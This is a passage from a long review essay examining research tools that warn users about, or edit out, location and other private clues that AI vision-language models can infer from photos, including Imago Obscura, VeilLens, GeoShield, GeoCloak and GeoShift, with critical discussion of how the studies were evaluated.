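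These figures don't measure how many photos gave away a location, because Tesseract detects text of any kind and the paper describes no step that separates a street name from a slogan on a T-shirt. But unlikely text can still help locate a photo. When one participant uploaded a screenshot, the app highlighted the mobile carrier's name in the status bar. He realised that the name could show which country he was in, because he used a different carrier at home.

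Nobody checked the location guesses for accuracy. To protect participants' privacy, the researchers stored neither the photos nor their GPS data, so they couldn't compare GPT-4's answers with the true locations. They also don't say how precise an answer had to be to count, so naming a country may have counted the same as naming a building.

A separate test gives a rough idea of how often GPT-4 might have been right. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models, including two versions of GPT-4. On photos chosen to resemble social media posts, GPT-4 Turbo came within a kilometre of the true location 60% of the time and GPT-4o 57%. About 85% of those photos contained text, which probably helped. The two models named the right city only 35% and 38% of the time when averaged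 over four datasets, many of whose pictures were less distinctive.

If the app's guesses were similar, many were wrong. But Grainge and colleagues asked for a guess on every photo, while the app reported landmarks in only about a quarter of its photos, which may have been the easier ones. Participants knew where they had taken their photos and could have spotted a mistake immediately. The published interview findings mention no mistakes, but that is much weaker evidence than a count would be.

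The 309 unflagged photos were not necessarily safe, especially from newer models. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on ordinary outdoor photos, excluding any with famous landmarks or direct location indicators. The model placed 58.48% of them within 25 kilometres of where they were taken and 25.71% within one kilometre. An app built on such a model would probably flag some of the photos that GPT-4 passed.

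### Surprise at what the model could work out

The researchers grouped recurring ideas from the interview transcripts into themes. They report how many of the 19 participants raised each point, but participants who didn't mention a point did not necessarily disagree with it.

Fourteen participants said they were surprised by how well the app could detect locations. One had uploaded the mountain photo. "I thought that all mountains should look the same," she said, but the app named the city she was in. Another had taken a picture in a lecture hall with a tiny university emblem in one corner. She was "shocked" that the app identified the university, because the emblem contained no text.

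Their surprise fits Privacy International's claim that most people don't know AI tools can do this. It is also some of the study's more convincing evidence, because these participants described specific photos and knew the right answers. Four participants also thought of indirect clues, such as the carrier name and timestamps in screenshots.

But people who are surprised by an inference may not want to keep the location secret. The woman who was shocked by the emblem also said she liked tagging her posts with locations, because the tags helped her remember and organise events in her life. She was one of five participants who preferred to tag their location in some situations, particularly when travelling or eating out. She decides what to disclose when she adds a tag, but she hadn't known that the lecture hall photo disclosed anything.

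### What participants planned to do

Ten participants said they intended to change how they took or shared photos. One said that when she saw a street name or a bus stop, "I move my camera away from it". Another had begun to guess which parts of a picture were sensitive before uploading it, then used the app to see what she had missed. Both described things they were already doing, which is slightly stronger evidence than an intention, though still self-reported. The second woman might need the app less if her guesses improved, but the study didn't test this.

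Seven participants said they would reconsider posting photos online. Ma and colleagues quote one of them speaking hypothetically: "Definitely, you would think twice about posting". The interview questions included a request for an example of a photo that the participant had decided not to share after using the app, and a question about changes to social media settings. The published findings include no such example and no changes to settings.

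Three participants said the app made them more comfortable about sharing. One compared it to a moderator. Another, the woman with the mountain photo, said she was now more likely to share because the app could help protect her privacy. That may be a good result if people share more photos and the app finds the clues in them, but if it misses some, they may end up more exposed than before and wrongly believe they are safe.

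### Repeated warnings, spoiled photos and the right level of detail

Nine participants talked about privacy warnings, and their views were mixed. One thought people needed to see them "again and again". Another found warnings useful but said too many became "numbing". She expected to ignore warnings about minor matters, such as the layout of a home, but pay attention to warnings about serious ones, such as a visible address. Both participants may be right, because people can forget a single warning but get used to repeated ones.

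The app showed the same message for every landmark photo. With 181 landmark photos among 19 people, the average participant would have seen it nine or ten times in two weeks. Participants suggested making the warnings more specific, either by showing what could happen if a location leaked or by varying the message with the situation. The study didn't test either idea.

Ten participants mentioned a conflict between privacy and how a photo looks. One said that he used to care only about whether a picture looked good, but would now rather share photos that were "less pleasing, less aesthetic, but more secure". Another found it hard to hide a location without ruining the picture when a recognisable place filled most of the frame. A third rarely blurred anything, but on Instagram she sometimes covered private details with text on a coloured background, so that the post still looked deliberate.

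Three participants thought it would be better to check the scene while taking the picture. If the phone highlighted a landmark in the viewfinder, they could change the angle instead of editing the photo later. This would help with a bus stop, but less with a gate that the father wants in the picture.

Three participants were comfortable with a photo revealing their city or country but less willing to share the exact place. One of them added that distance and timing mattered, and that a photo taken close to where he was now could be a threat. The app's warning takes account of timing but doesn't distinguish between a city and a street. This participant would want to know if a photo revealed his street, but might consider a warning about one that revealed only Melbourne a false alarm.

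Some private details are unrelated to location. One participant imagined a photo with a friend's birthday present on the table. She would know to cover it with a sticker because it was a secret, but an AI model would not have that information. For such reasons, participants who wanted AI to help them choose or edit photos still wanted to make the final decision.

Their trust in the tool also depended on who ran it. Fourteen of them did not trust institutions, especially large technology companies, with their data. One said an app that worked offline would be more trustworthy than this one, which sent each photo to OpenAI.

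### How far the findings can be trusted

Ma and colleagues did not track what participants posted, so their results concern awareness and intention and cannot show how large the gap between awareness and action was. They acknowledge that two weeks is unlikely to change behaviour, and they call for longer studies that record what people do.

The app could have collected some of the missing evidence without storing photos, for example by counting how often people edited a flagged photo, saved the original anyway or passed the second analysis. The paper reports none of these figures. They wouldn't show which version people posted, but they would show whether participants used the editing tools when the app found a problem.

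Self-selection probably made the participants more receptive than average Instagram users. They were willing to spend two weeks on a study of photo privacy, and Ma and colleagues suggest that so many were women because women tend to worry more about sharing personal information online. Such people are more likely to say they will be careful. They may also have known more about privacy risks beforehand, yet 14 of them were still surprised.

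Participants used the app every day because the researchers had asked them to and were paying them, which is a bigger problem for predicting how it would work outside a study. Most people would have to remember to open a separate app before every post, and may soon stop. One participant said that a check inside the social media app would be more convenient. People who have to find something to analyse every day may also upload screenshots and scenery out of curiosity, so the 54.7% figure is not an estimate of how many posted photos the app would flag.

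Interviewers' expectations may also have influenced the answers. Participants knew that the team had built the app to raise awareness, and some questions hinted at the answer the team hoped for. Interviewers asked whether participants had become "more cautious" about the photos they took or shared, and asked for an example of a photo they had not shared, as if there must be one. Other questions were more neutral, such as whether the app had influenced their willingness to share.

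This kind of influence can be strong. In *Yours is Better!* (2012), Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed 200 men in Bangalore the same video on two identical phones, and the interviewer said that one phone used her new video player. Of the men with a preference, 103 chose her phone and 41 chose the other. Among the university students, the split was 49 to 25. When the researchers made the interviewer's video visibly worse, 10 of 50 students still preferred it, compared with 1 of 50 when she had not linked herself to either video.

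People may have been more enthusiastic about the app because it was new. *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes* (Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock, 2026; a different Ma) found that labelling a mouse or keyboard "new" changed people's preferences more than their performance.

Neither experiment shows how much the answers about the photo app were inflated. Participants were not simply being polite, since some called repeated warnings numbing, complained that edits were difficult or said they would keep tagging restaurants. Politeness is also a less likely explanation for their accounts of surprise than for their stated intentions, because telling the app's developers that you will be more careful is easier than making up a story about a tiny emblem in a lecture hall.

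## Imago Obscura, an editing assistant that explains risks

Ma and colleagues' app showed the same message for every landmark, and some participants wanted warnings tailored to the photo and situation. Monteiro and colleagues designed Imago Obscura to give more personal advice. The user says why they want to share a photo and what worries them about it. The tool then lists the risks it finds, suggests edits and carries out the ones the user accepts. Besides location clues, it looks for identifying details, signs of personal habits, confidential documents and bystanders.

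### What experienced image editors found difficult

Before building the tool, the researchers watched seven people with 18 months to 10 years of image-editing experience edit photos for privacy. The participants chose pictures from a set whose content other people had rated as sensitive, and imagined a reason for sharing each picture and a worry about it. They then edited the pictures in Krita, an open-source graphics program to which the researchers had added AI tools.

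Editors who picked the same photo often hid different things because they imagined different audiences. One thought of family and friends who might be uncomfortable that someone was gay, and another thought blonde hair might identify a person in some countries. The researchers also gave editors a list of sensitive content, which reminded several of them of risks they had forgotten, but some found it too long to keep consulting.

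Editing the photos was also harder than expected. Most of the seven had trouble selecting exactly the object they wanted to change. Many blurred or pixelated things out of habit, although other techniques hide more, and one person had forgotten how to use the alternatives. Monteiro and colleagues derived five design requirements from these difficulties.

| What the editors did | Requirement | Feature in the tool |
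|---|---|---|
| Hid different things in the same photo | Let users express their purpose and worries | Two questions in plain language, and a way to mark worrying areas |
| Overlooked risks until a list reminded them | Raise awareness of risky content | A short list of risks specific to the photo |
| Wanted to keep what made the picture worth sharing | Support informed decisions | An explanation of each risk and of each edit's pros and cons |
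| Struggled to select objects and relied on familiar edits | Make effective edits easy | One click to select an object and one to change it |
| Liked AI help but wanted control over the result | Leave the user in charge | Options to refuse, adjust or undo any edit |

The editors worked on strangers' photos, and their worries were invented. Beginners probably have the same difficulties with selecting and editing, but the study is weaker evidence of what people fear about their own pictures.

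### One photo from worry to edit

In one of the paper's examples, someone wants to share a picture of their home office, but a few recognisable buildings visible through the window could reveal where the home is.

The user opens the photo in Krita, where Imago Obscura runs as a plug-in, and answers two questions, one about their main purpose in sharing it and one about any privacy concerns. They can also click on something that worries them, and the tool highlights it in green.

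Florence-2, an object-detection model, then draws a labelled box around each object it finds. GPT-4o, the VLM that judges the risks, receives the original photo, the version with boxes and the user's answers. It also gets a list of 16 kinds of sensitive content and a list of common privacy risks, both drawn from earlier research. It is instructed to address the user's own worries before looking for risks the user hasn't mentioned.

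For each risk, GPT-4o returns a warning of no more than five words, a severity (high, medium or low), the objects responsible and the likely threat actors, meaning the people or organisations that might exploit the information. In the home office example, the warning is "Exposes your location" and the cause is "Cityscape seen from window".

GPT-4o then suggests up to two edits for each object from a list of nine, which includes blurring, covering with a solid box, removal, and replacement with generated content. It is instructed to favour edits that look good, such as removal and generated replacements, and to give as many disadvantages as advantages for each suggestion. For the home office, it recommends replacing the view.

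If the user agrees, Florence-2 locates the window again and the Segment Anything Model, which traces the outlines of objects, selects the window's exact pixels. The user confirms or corrects the selection, and the image generator Stable Diffusion fills it with a different view. The user can discard the result, ask for another or keep the original window. Someone posing in front of the Eiffel Tower, for example, may accept the location risk. The father could keep the stone gate in his picnic photo and hide only the number plate.

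GPT-4o is prompted to give a high severity rating to risks involving anything the user has marked, so a user who marks the window may see a high rating partly because they marked it. Yet some people in the later lab study were unsure whether their worries were valid, and felt that the ratings resolved their doubts.

### How often the risk analysis matched human labels

Monteiro and colleagues tested the risk analysis on DIPA2, the dataset of people's judgements about objects in photos. In the table, precision is the share of the tool's positive answers that matched the human labels, and recall is the share of the human labels that the tool found.

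| Task | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an object is sensitive | 70% | 63% | 53% |
| Name the category of risk | 83% | 16% | 57% |
| Rate severity as high, medium or low | 73% | – | – |

The tool missed nearly half of the objects that people had labelled sensitive, and more than a third of the objects it flagged had no such label. Based on the first row's figures, about 39% of the objects were sensitive, so a program that called every object harmless would have been right 61% of the time, while the tool was right 70% of the time.

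The 83% score for risk categories is even less impressive than it looks, because most categories don't apply to most objects and a program gets credit for each one it correctly leaves out. If the figures in that row pool all the labels, only about 5% of the possible labels applied, so a program that never named a category would have scored about 95%.

The researchers consider the performance good enough for an assistant because the user makes the final decision, and they note that a better model could replace GPT-4o. Users can dismiss false alarms, but their judgement helps much less with missed risks because they get no warning to consider.

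The people who labelled DIPA2 may have overlooked location clues that a VLM can use, so the tool could get a perfect score on this test and still miss such clues.

### What fifteen people said about the tool

For the lab study, Monteiro and colleagues recruited 15 students and researchers aged 18 to 31. Each brought four of their own photos, two they had shared online and two they had wanted to share but withheld because of privacy concerns. Some had withheld photos because other people in them hadn't consented. Others worried about revealing a private space or a location, or about viewers misunderstanding the picture.

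Participants heard what the tool was for, watched a video about it and then tried it on all four photos in a session of about an hour. They had to load each photo, describe their purpose or concerns and look at the risks, but editing was optional. They answered questions before and after each photo, and a final questionnaire covered awareness, motivation and ability, the three barriers in Das and colleagues' framework. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5, with scores reversed for negatively worded statements.

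| Barrier | Statement | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | The tool helped me recognise privacy risks in my images | 4.53 |
| Awareness | It increased my understanding of those risks | 3.93 |
| Awareness | I am more aware of the available editing techniques | 4.60 |
| Motivation | It made me more likely to consider reducing risks | 4.13 |
| Motivation | I feel motivated to address risks in images I share | 4.33 |
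| Motivation | I feel confident that I can share images while reducing key risks | 4.00 |
| Ability | It made addressing risks easier | 4.40 |
| Ability | It helped me identify risks I hadn't considered | 4.00 |
| Ability | It helped me apply editing techniques effectively | 3.80 |
| Ability | It made me more confident about sharing | 3.80 |

The scores are high, but participants gave them only once, after using the tool. Someone who already felt motivated to protect their photos would have agreed with that statement anyway. As in the study by Ma and colleagues, participants also knew what the researchers hoped the tool would do, which may have raised the scores.

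The interviews give better evidence of awareness, because participants named particular things they had missed. One hadn't thought that someone might identify a building in a photo. Another had overlooked a logo that could reveal where she was. A third, who had already posted a photo unblurred, noticed that someone in the background cared a great deal about privacy, and said they would blur the photo before posting it again.

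Participants were less sure that they would use the tool often. That statement averaged 3.47, the lowest of the usability scores.

### Photos already shared and photos held back

Before using the tool, participants rated how strongly they agreed that a photo contained privacy risks that would make them hesitate to share it. Afterwards, they answered the same question about the modified photo. Both times, they also rated how well the photo captured what they wanted to express.

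| Photos | Number | Change in perceived risk | Change in how well the photo expressed their purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60 | −1.20 | −0.12 |
| Withheld | 30 | −2.26 | +0.10 |
| Already shared | 30 | −0.13 | −0.33 |

Ratings for withheld photos fell by more than two of the four points between the ends of the scale, a statistically significant drop, while the small drop for shared photos was not significant. Monteiro and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to where the ratings started. People had withheld photos because they seemed risky, so those ratings had more room to fall, while few people had serious concerns about photos they had already posted.

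The average change for shared photos combines increases and decreases in perceived risk. Individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.38 points, too wide a spread for an average this close to zero unless some photos seemed riskier afterwards. For those photos, the tool may have pointed out a risk that the participant then left in the picture. In that case, the warning would have succeeded even though it raised average perceived risk.

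The change in the table can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the edit, because participants were asked about the original photo beforehand and the edited one afterwards. Hearing that a window reveals your address should make the original photo seem riskier, and replacing the view through it should make the edited version seem safer.

*Obfuscation Remedies Harms Arising from Content Flagging of Photos* (Li and Caine, 2022) separated the effects of warnings and editing tools by comparing three interfaces for sharing photos. The basic version only let people choose who would see a photo, the second also flagged sensitive content, and the third added tools for hiding that content. People perceived more risk and were less willing to share with the second version than with the basic one. Adding the editing tools returned both measures to the basic version's level. This suggests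 that the reassurance in the Imago Obscura study came from the edits, and that its warnings alone might have made people more worried.

Monteiro and colleagues could have measured the effect of the warnings separately from the edits, because they asked participants how comfortable they were with sharing the original photo both before and after using the tool. The paper doesn't report that comparison. It also doesn't report how many photos participants edited, so some of the "modified" photos may be unchanged.

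### Edits that spoil the picture

The tool was meant to reduce risk without defeating the purpose of sharing, and the ratings suggest that it usually did. No change in how well the photos expressed their purpose was statistically significant. A rough calculation that treats the 60 photos as independent puts the true average change between a loss of about 0.4 points and a gain of about 0.2. A large average loss is therefore unlikely, but the interviews show that some edits failed badly.

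One participant refused to use an edited image because it would no longer "have that spirit" of the moment. Another was happy to blur small things, but saw no point in posting a picture if the whole setting was changed. A third found a cartoon avatar "cheesy" and did not want viewers to know that she had worried about privacy. Obvious edits can attract attention, since viewers may wonder what the owner was hiding.

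Better image generation would solve some of these problems. One participant replaced a roof and saw no trade-off because the picture still looked natural. This case is promising for a privacy tool because a roof can help reveal where a photo was taken, but few viewers would miss the original.

A convincing edit can also mislead viewers. One participant replaced the fast food on their plate with something healthier, which protects their public image more than their privacy. Another wanted to replace a younger sibling with a different person, then chose a pet because it seemed less deceptive. The researchers recommend marking generated content so that viewers can tell when a photo has been edited, though the participant who wanted to hide her worries would presumably dislike that.

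### Lower perceived risk, unknown exposure

The researchers didn't test what strangers or a VLM could still infer from the edited photos, so the fall in perceived risk doesn't show that the photos became safer. In their VeilLens study, Jin and colleagues did show participants what a model could still infer after each edit.

Imago Obscura's ratings of its edits don't fill this gap, because they don't cover what a model could infer from the rest of the photo. The tool describes blurring as weak and generated replacement as strong, for example, based on earlier research on how well people recognise hidden content. One source, Li, Vishwamitra and colleagues' *Effectiveness and Users' Experience of Obfuscation as a Privacy-Enhancing Technology*, tested edits against human recognition in an online experiment with 271 participants.

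Monteiro and colleagues limit their claims by excluding attacks by automated systems without a human analyst, as well as information in captions and metadata. But a stranger who uploads the photo to a chatbot is still a human analyst, so the most obvious attack with a VLM seems to be among the threats they set out to address.

The study found its large drop in perceived risk among photos that their owners had chosen not to post. Editing can reduce exposure when someone would have posted the photo anyway, but an unposted photo exposes nothing to strangers online, so posting even a well-edited version can only increase that exposure or leave it unchanged.

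The drop could plausibly lead to more posting. One participant said the tool made her more comfortable about posting photos she had held back. In the interviews, some people expected to share fewer pictures, while others felt more confident because they believed the tool had dealt with every risk. The researchers warn that users may rely on it too much and need to know that some risk can remain. They didn't follow up to see which photos participants posted.

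Psychology experiments suggest why the confident reaction might be common. *Misplaced Confidences*, by Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, describes three experiments in which students disclosed more when they felt more in control of publication. In one, students answered questions about sensitive behaviour such as stealing and drug use. Some read that answering a question gave the researchers permission to publish the answer, so they could keep it private only by skipping the question. Others could tick a box to agree to publication, and they let the researchers publish more. In one group with such a box, every student also agreed to publish their gender, age and country of birth, which made them easier to identify.

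That experiment involved no photos, and ticking a box is different from removing a real clue. Still, Imago Obscura's users felt strongly in control, with an average rating of 3.91 out of 5. They can choose what happens to the window, but a stranger could still use the rest of the picture in ways they can't control.

The tool uses GPT-4o, so participants also had to let it send OpenAI the pictures they had withheld for privacy reasons. The researchers leave this risk out of their threat model and say no participant raised it directly.

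### Why more posting may count as success

More posting is not necessarily a failure by the researchers' own standard, because Monteiro and colleagues want to help people balance privacy against the benefits of sharing. They describe self-censorship as one of the crude strategies people fall back on when they lack better tools. Their paper includes a scenario about Bob, a father who wants to show his extended family holiday photos but worries that someone will misuse his children's pictures. He can share nothing, spend hours blurring faces or post only scenery, and he is unhappy with all three options. If the tool lets Bob post a picture in which nobody can recognise his children, he benefits, but a count of protective actions would record the post as a loss.

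The argument depends on whether the edit works. If the edited picture reveals no more than Bob intends, contact with his relatives justifies the extra posting. But if a stranger can still find the children's school, the tool has led a cautious father to take a risk he would otherwise have avoided, and his children bear much of it.

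## VeilLens, a tool that edits a photo and checks what still leaks

Imago Obscura doesn't tell users whether a stranger's chatbot could still work out where an edited photo was taken. VeilLens, which Jin and colleagues presented in November 2026, adds that check. After the photo is edited, a VLM tries to infer the private information from the new version. If the VLM succeeds, VeilLens searches for clues it missed. The researchers also gave the edited photos to other VLMs, representing those a stranger might use, to measure directly how much private information still leaked.

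### The loop, with the stone gate as an example

Users first set a limit on what the photo may reveal. For location, VeilLens has five levels of precision: block (within 0.5 km), street (1 km), neighbourhood (5 km), city (10 km) and region (100 km). With city-level protection, the tool proposes edits to clues that reveal the city or anything more precise, and leaves clues that suggest only the region. Some people who tried the phone app had wanted a distinction like this.

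A VLM, by default GPT-5, then lists the clues in the photo and fills in a short record for each. This is the record for the stone gate, slightly reworded:

| Part of the record | Entry for the gate |
|---|---|
| Risk level | City or region |
| Description | Stone gate with a round arch |
| Object to find | Gate |
| Details to remove | Medieval style, ancient gate |
| Details to keep | Rounded arch, aged stone |
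| Reasoning | The distinct medieval look matches the Sterntor in Bonn |

An object detector uses the description to find the gate in the picture, so its accuracy depends on the wording. When Jin and colleagues compared three styles of description, the detector drew a correct box for 89% of short phrases like the one above, 76% of free-form explanations and 64% of bare labels such as "building". A second program then traces the object's outline inside the box.

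The father now sees the outlined gate with its risk level and the reasoning, and he can accept or reject the edit. If he accepts, an image generator repaints only the gate. Its instructions specify which details to keep and which to avoid, and an estimate of the scene's depth keeps the new gate in the same position and roughly the same shape. The edited photo would show a different old stone archway from the one where his family stopped.

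GPT-5 then examines the whole edited photo. If it can still infer more than the father allowed, the tool covers the clues it has already handled, so that it doesn't keep finding the gate, and searches the rest. The tool can also search enlarged sections of the picture. If it finds, say, a church tower in the background, it puts the tower through the same steps and GPT-5 checks the photo again.

The loop ends when GPT-5 finds nothing beyond the limit, when the search finds no more clues the tool can edit, or when the tool reaches the maximum number of rounds. In one run of 100 street photos, 18 reached that maximum. If the photo never passes, VeilLens returns it with a notice that the requested protection is unverified, and the father could then decide not to post it.

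The gate also shows how a wrong risk level could cause trouble. Anyone who recognises the Sterntor learns the street as well as the city, but the record lists it as a city or region clue. With street-level protection, the tool might therefore not propose editing the gate, and only the final check could catch the mistake.

### How many edited photos VLMs could still locate

Jin and colleagues ran the main location test on 500 dashcam pictures from 20 cities, 18 of them in Germany. Four VLMs tried to locate each picture before and after editing. None of them was GPT-5, so a photo that passed the tool's own check could still fail the test.

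The researchers compared VeilLens with several other defences. One was *GeoShield* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2025), which changes almost every pixel by an amount meant to be too small to notice. It uses a VLM to describe the scene without any geographic detail, compares that description with what image-recognition models pick up from the photo, and treats the difference as location information. It then adjusts the pixels to disturb this information, within a limit on how much each pixel may change. Another was GPT-Image-2, OpenAI's image generator, which edited each photo in one go from a written instruction.

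The table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the four attackers. The last column comes from 100 of the photos.

| Version of the photo | Located within 0.5 km | Within 10 km | Within 100 km | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 40.2% | 74.4% | 87.2% | – |
| Text blurred | 37.6% | 70.0% | 82.4% | 0.5% |
| Random noise | 28.0% | 57.8% | 74.6% | 9.8% |
| GeoShield | 25.2% | 49.8% | 66.8% | 99.3% |
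| GPT-Image-2 | 17.4% | 38.2% | 50.4% | 99.8% |
| VeilLens | 14.6% | 36.4% | 52.8% | 19.7% |

VeilLens reduced the number of location guesses that landed within half a kilometre by almost two thirds. However, the researchers had set it to city-level protection, which counts any guess within 10 km as a failure, and by that standard it failed on 36.4% of the photos. Blurring text alone barely helped, which is a problem for the phone app because its automatic buttons hid only text.

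VeilLens's lead over GPT-Image-2 is small. At half a kilometre it is 14 photos out of 500, which could be chance, and with Gemini 3 Flash as the attacker GPT-Image-2 was very slightly ahead. VeilLens has a clearer advantage in changing less of the photo. In one picture from Jena it repainted number plates and a direction sign naming Weimar, and in another a detour sign and a pub sign advertising a regional beer, altering about 1% of the pixels each time. GPT-Image-2 redraws the entire picture, which in a family photo would include everyone's faces. VeilLens has to repaint much more when the clues are building fronts or distinctive paving.

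VeilLens also worked on 200 street-level pictures from 20 cities around the world. The share that Gemini 3 Flash could locate to within half a kilometre fell from 14.5% to 4.5% with VeilLens, and to 11.0% with GeoShield. But these are street scenes, and holiday photos have different clues and people in the foreground, so the percentages may not carry over to the pictures families post.

### Why one round of edits leaves clues behind

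Jin and colleagues followed 100 of the dashcam pictures through three rounds of editing. The table shows how often an attacker still found the location.

| Version | Street (within 1 km) | City (within 10 km) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 29% | 52% |
| After round 1 | 13% | 29% |
| After round 2 | 8% | 19% |
| After round 3 | 5% | 15% |

A VLM tends to report only the most obvious clues, so the first list is incomplete, and an attacker can use the clues that remain. The second row shows the position of someone who blurs only a street sign. The 5% is probably too low for a strong attacker, though. On the full set of unedited photos, Gemini 3.1 Pro found the street 55.2% of the time, nearly twice the starting figure here.

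In *Not Where You Think*, Shi and colleagues looked at which clues a model mentioned when it located a photo correctly. For guesses within a kilometre, it mentioned signs in 69.2% of cases and small street fixtures in 65.7%. For photos it placed only roughly, it mentioned plants and climate in 75.4% of cases each. A tool can repaint a sign, but changing the vegetation and the light would make a different picture. This may be why Gemini 3.1 Pro still placed over half of the photos edited by VeilLens within 100 km.

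A passed check means only that GPT-5 couldn't make the inference. OpenAI's models were much weaker than Google's at locating photos, and GPT-5.2 placed only 11.4% of the unedited ones within half a kilometre. The father may therefore get approval for a photo that a stranger can locate with another model. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the VLM inside the tool limits the protection. VeilLens also checks the photo only once, but the photo stays online as models improve.

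Posting several photos adds to the risk, and VeilLens looks at one photo at a time. Suppose the father posts five edited pictures from the same spot, and a stranger's model has a 14.6% chance of locating each one. If those chances were independent, the model would have about a 55% chance of locating at least one (1 − 0.854^5). The real figure could be lower because the pictures share a background, or higher because the stranger could combine clues from all five.

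The default version also sends the unedited photo to OpenAI. To avoid this, the researchers replaced GPT-5 with Qwen3.5-122B, an open model run on their own hardware. In a test on 100 photos, the share that Gemini 3 Flash could locate to within a kilometre fell from 51% to 24%. It fell to 13% when GPT-5 did the checking and to 28% with GeoShield. The open model usually recognised the country and region but not the city, so it missed more precise clues. Even compressed, it takes up 71 gigabytes, far too much for a phone.

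### Faces, documents and relationships

VeilLens can also hide other kinds of private information. On 500 photos, it reduced the average CPRT risk score from 0.314 to 0.161 (48.7%), with GPT-5.2 as the judge. Among the 273 photos with the highest true scores, the average fell from 0.522 to 0.246. About half of the photos needed no edits.

For this test the researchers set the tool to remove only clues at CPRT's two most serious levels, such as faces and identity documents, so it leaves location clues, which are at Level 3. In one of their examples, VeilLens hides a speaker and the contact details on a slide but leaves banners that reveal the event. With the same setting, it would hide the girl's face and the number plate in the picnic photo but leave the gate. The scores are also a VLM's overall impression, and VLMs tend to underrate risks that come from a combination of cues, so a photo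 with a low score after editing may still reveal a lot.

VeilLens had its largest effect on relationship classification. Jin and colleagues had four VLMs classify 1,109 pairs of people as friends, family, a couple, colleagues, customer and seller, or unrelated. After VeilLens edited the photos, accuracy fell from 67.5–73.1% to 4.1–5.8%, a relative reduction of at least 92%. The dataset already marked where each person was, and VeilLens anonymised the people by altering their face areas rather than by finding and repainting subtle clues.

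For the father, that would mean removing his daughter's face, when she is the reason he wants to share the picture. The result is also hard to interpret. Since 36% of the pairs were colleagues, an attacker who always answered "colleagues" would have done far better than the VLMs did after editing. Altering faces still leaves people's posture and closeness visible, so a stranger might guess that the three people are a family.

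### What 25 people said about prepared examples

In the user study, 25 participants looked at eight prepared examples, six about location, one about a face and one about a document. For each example, they saw the original and protected photos, what a model could infer from each, an explanation and a highlight over the edited areas. They then gave ratings from 1 to 7 and answered interview questions.

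Participants rated their prior awareness that AI can infer private information from photos at 4.64 on average. After seeing the examples, they rated how much location information the originals exposed at 5.43. These ratings don't measure a gain in awareness, because the first question was about AI in general and the second was about photos whose clues the researchers had just explained. Measuring a gain would require asking the same question before and after the examples, preferably about new photos without explanations, and comparing the answers with those of a control group.

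Other ratings are participants' own estimates of how much the tool helped. On average, they gave 5.69 for whether the highlights showed them why a photo was sensitive. They rated their surprise at how much the photos leaked at 4.75, only a little above the neutral 4, and answers varied widely.

Participants also chose which version of the six location examples they would rather share, and picked the protected one in 106 of 150 choices (70.7%). This suggests that the edits usually looked good enough to post, which some edits in the Imago Obscura study did not. The result is weaker evidence of what people would do with their own photos. Replacing the Sterntor with a different arch doesn't matter to someone who has never been to Bonn, but it might matter to the father. The participants also had no relatives waiting for the photo, and somebody else had already done the editing. With VeilLens,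 the father would have to review the clues himself. In a run on street photos, the tool found an average of 4.7 clues per picture and took well over a minute of computing time on a data-centre chip to process each one.

Participants also knew which version the researchers had protected, which may have swayed them as it swayed the men in the phone experiment by Dell and colleagues. In the study of novelty bias by Ma and colleagues, up to 77% of people preferred whichever of two identical tools was labelled "new". The 70.7% preference is no larger, so expectations could account for some of it. The researchers could have hidden which photo was edited and asked for a choice before explaining the risk.

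Thirteen of the 25 participants rated their willingness to use the current prototype at 6 or 7, but the study did not record whether they later edited or posted a photo. The leakage tests did not involve users, who might reject some edits. If people keep the gates and church towers that matter to them, their photos will leak more than the test photos did.

### Other defences and what they ask of the user

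Two other tools from October 2026 also edit clues before a photo is posted, but both need the photo's true location. *GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the location to decide when to stop editing. By default, it continues until its own VLM can no longer name even the right country. It undoes any edit that alters the main objects or changes the picture too much. Attackers named the right city for 41.2% of unedited photos, 19.7% after GeoShield and 9.9% after GeoCloak, averaged over 11 combinations of model and method. The median photo took GeoCloak 8.3 minutes and cost $0.32.

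Wu and colleagues left out photos dominated by a world-famous landmark, reasoning that someone who photographs the Eiffel Tower probably wants people to know they are in Paris. They also offer an interactive version in which users mark areas that must not change, then accept or undo each edit. Two people rated the quality of GeoCloak's pictures at 4.43 out of 5, compared with 2.53 for GeoShield's. The researchers haven't yet studied how people use the tool on their own photos.

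GeoShift, the tool in *Not Where You Think*, edits a photo to suggest a false location. It picks another place with similar terrain and vegetation, then changes small clues to match that place. In one example, it moves a photo of a ship from San Diego to Sydney by changing the ship's name, the lettering and the flag. Shi and colleagues found that removing clues without replacing them reduced an attacker's street-level success only from 16.95% to 10.86%, while GeoShift reduced it to 2.48%. The same attacker's city-level success fell from 48.38% to 44.00% with removal and to 9.14% with GeoShift.

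This method is more effective, but it requires the user to publish something untrue. It may mislead friends as well as the stranger, and a second photo from the same trip could reveal the deception, particularly if the tool edits that one to suggest a different city. In 65% of the cases where a photo could still be precisely located, the attacking model had detected that the clues conflicted and rejected the planted ones.

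At the other extreme, *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a social network or an outside service make subtle changes to photos before publishing them. In tests, each of the five commercial models located fewer than 5% of the altered photos to within a kilometre. Users would only have to consent, so this approach could protect people who would never open a privacy tool.

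| Tool | What the user provides | What changes in the photo | What the user can learn about the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeilLens | A limit, and a decision on each clue | The chosen clues | Which clues matter, why, and whether the edited photo passes |
| GeoCloak, interactive version | The true location, areas to protect and a decision on each edit | Small clues, sometimes with added noise | Which details the tool wants to change |
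| GeoShift | The true location | Small clues, rewritten to suggest another place | Little, unless the user compares the two versions |
| GeoShield | Only the photo | Almost every pixel, slightly | Nothing about individual clues |

Users learn less about privacy risks from tools that require less effort. If GeoShield protects someone's photos in the background, they have no reason to look more carefully at the next photo, or at one they send through an app without GeoShield. Shi and colleagues suggest that their tool could be useful even without editing, if it flagged high-risk photos and let people decide whether to share them.

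## Studies that showed people what AI infers from their data

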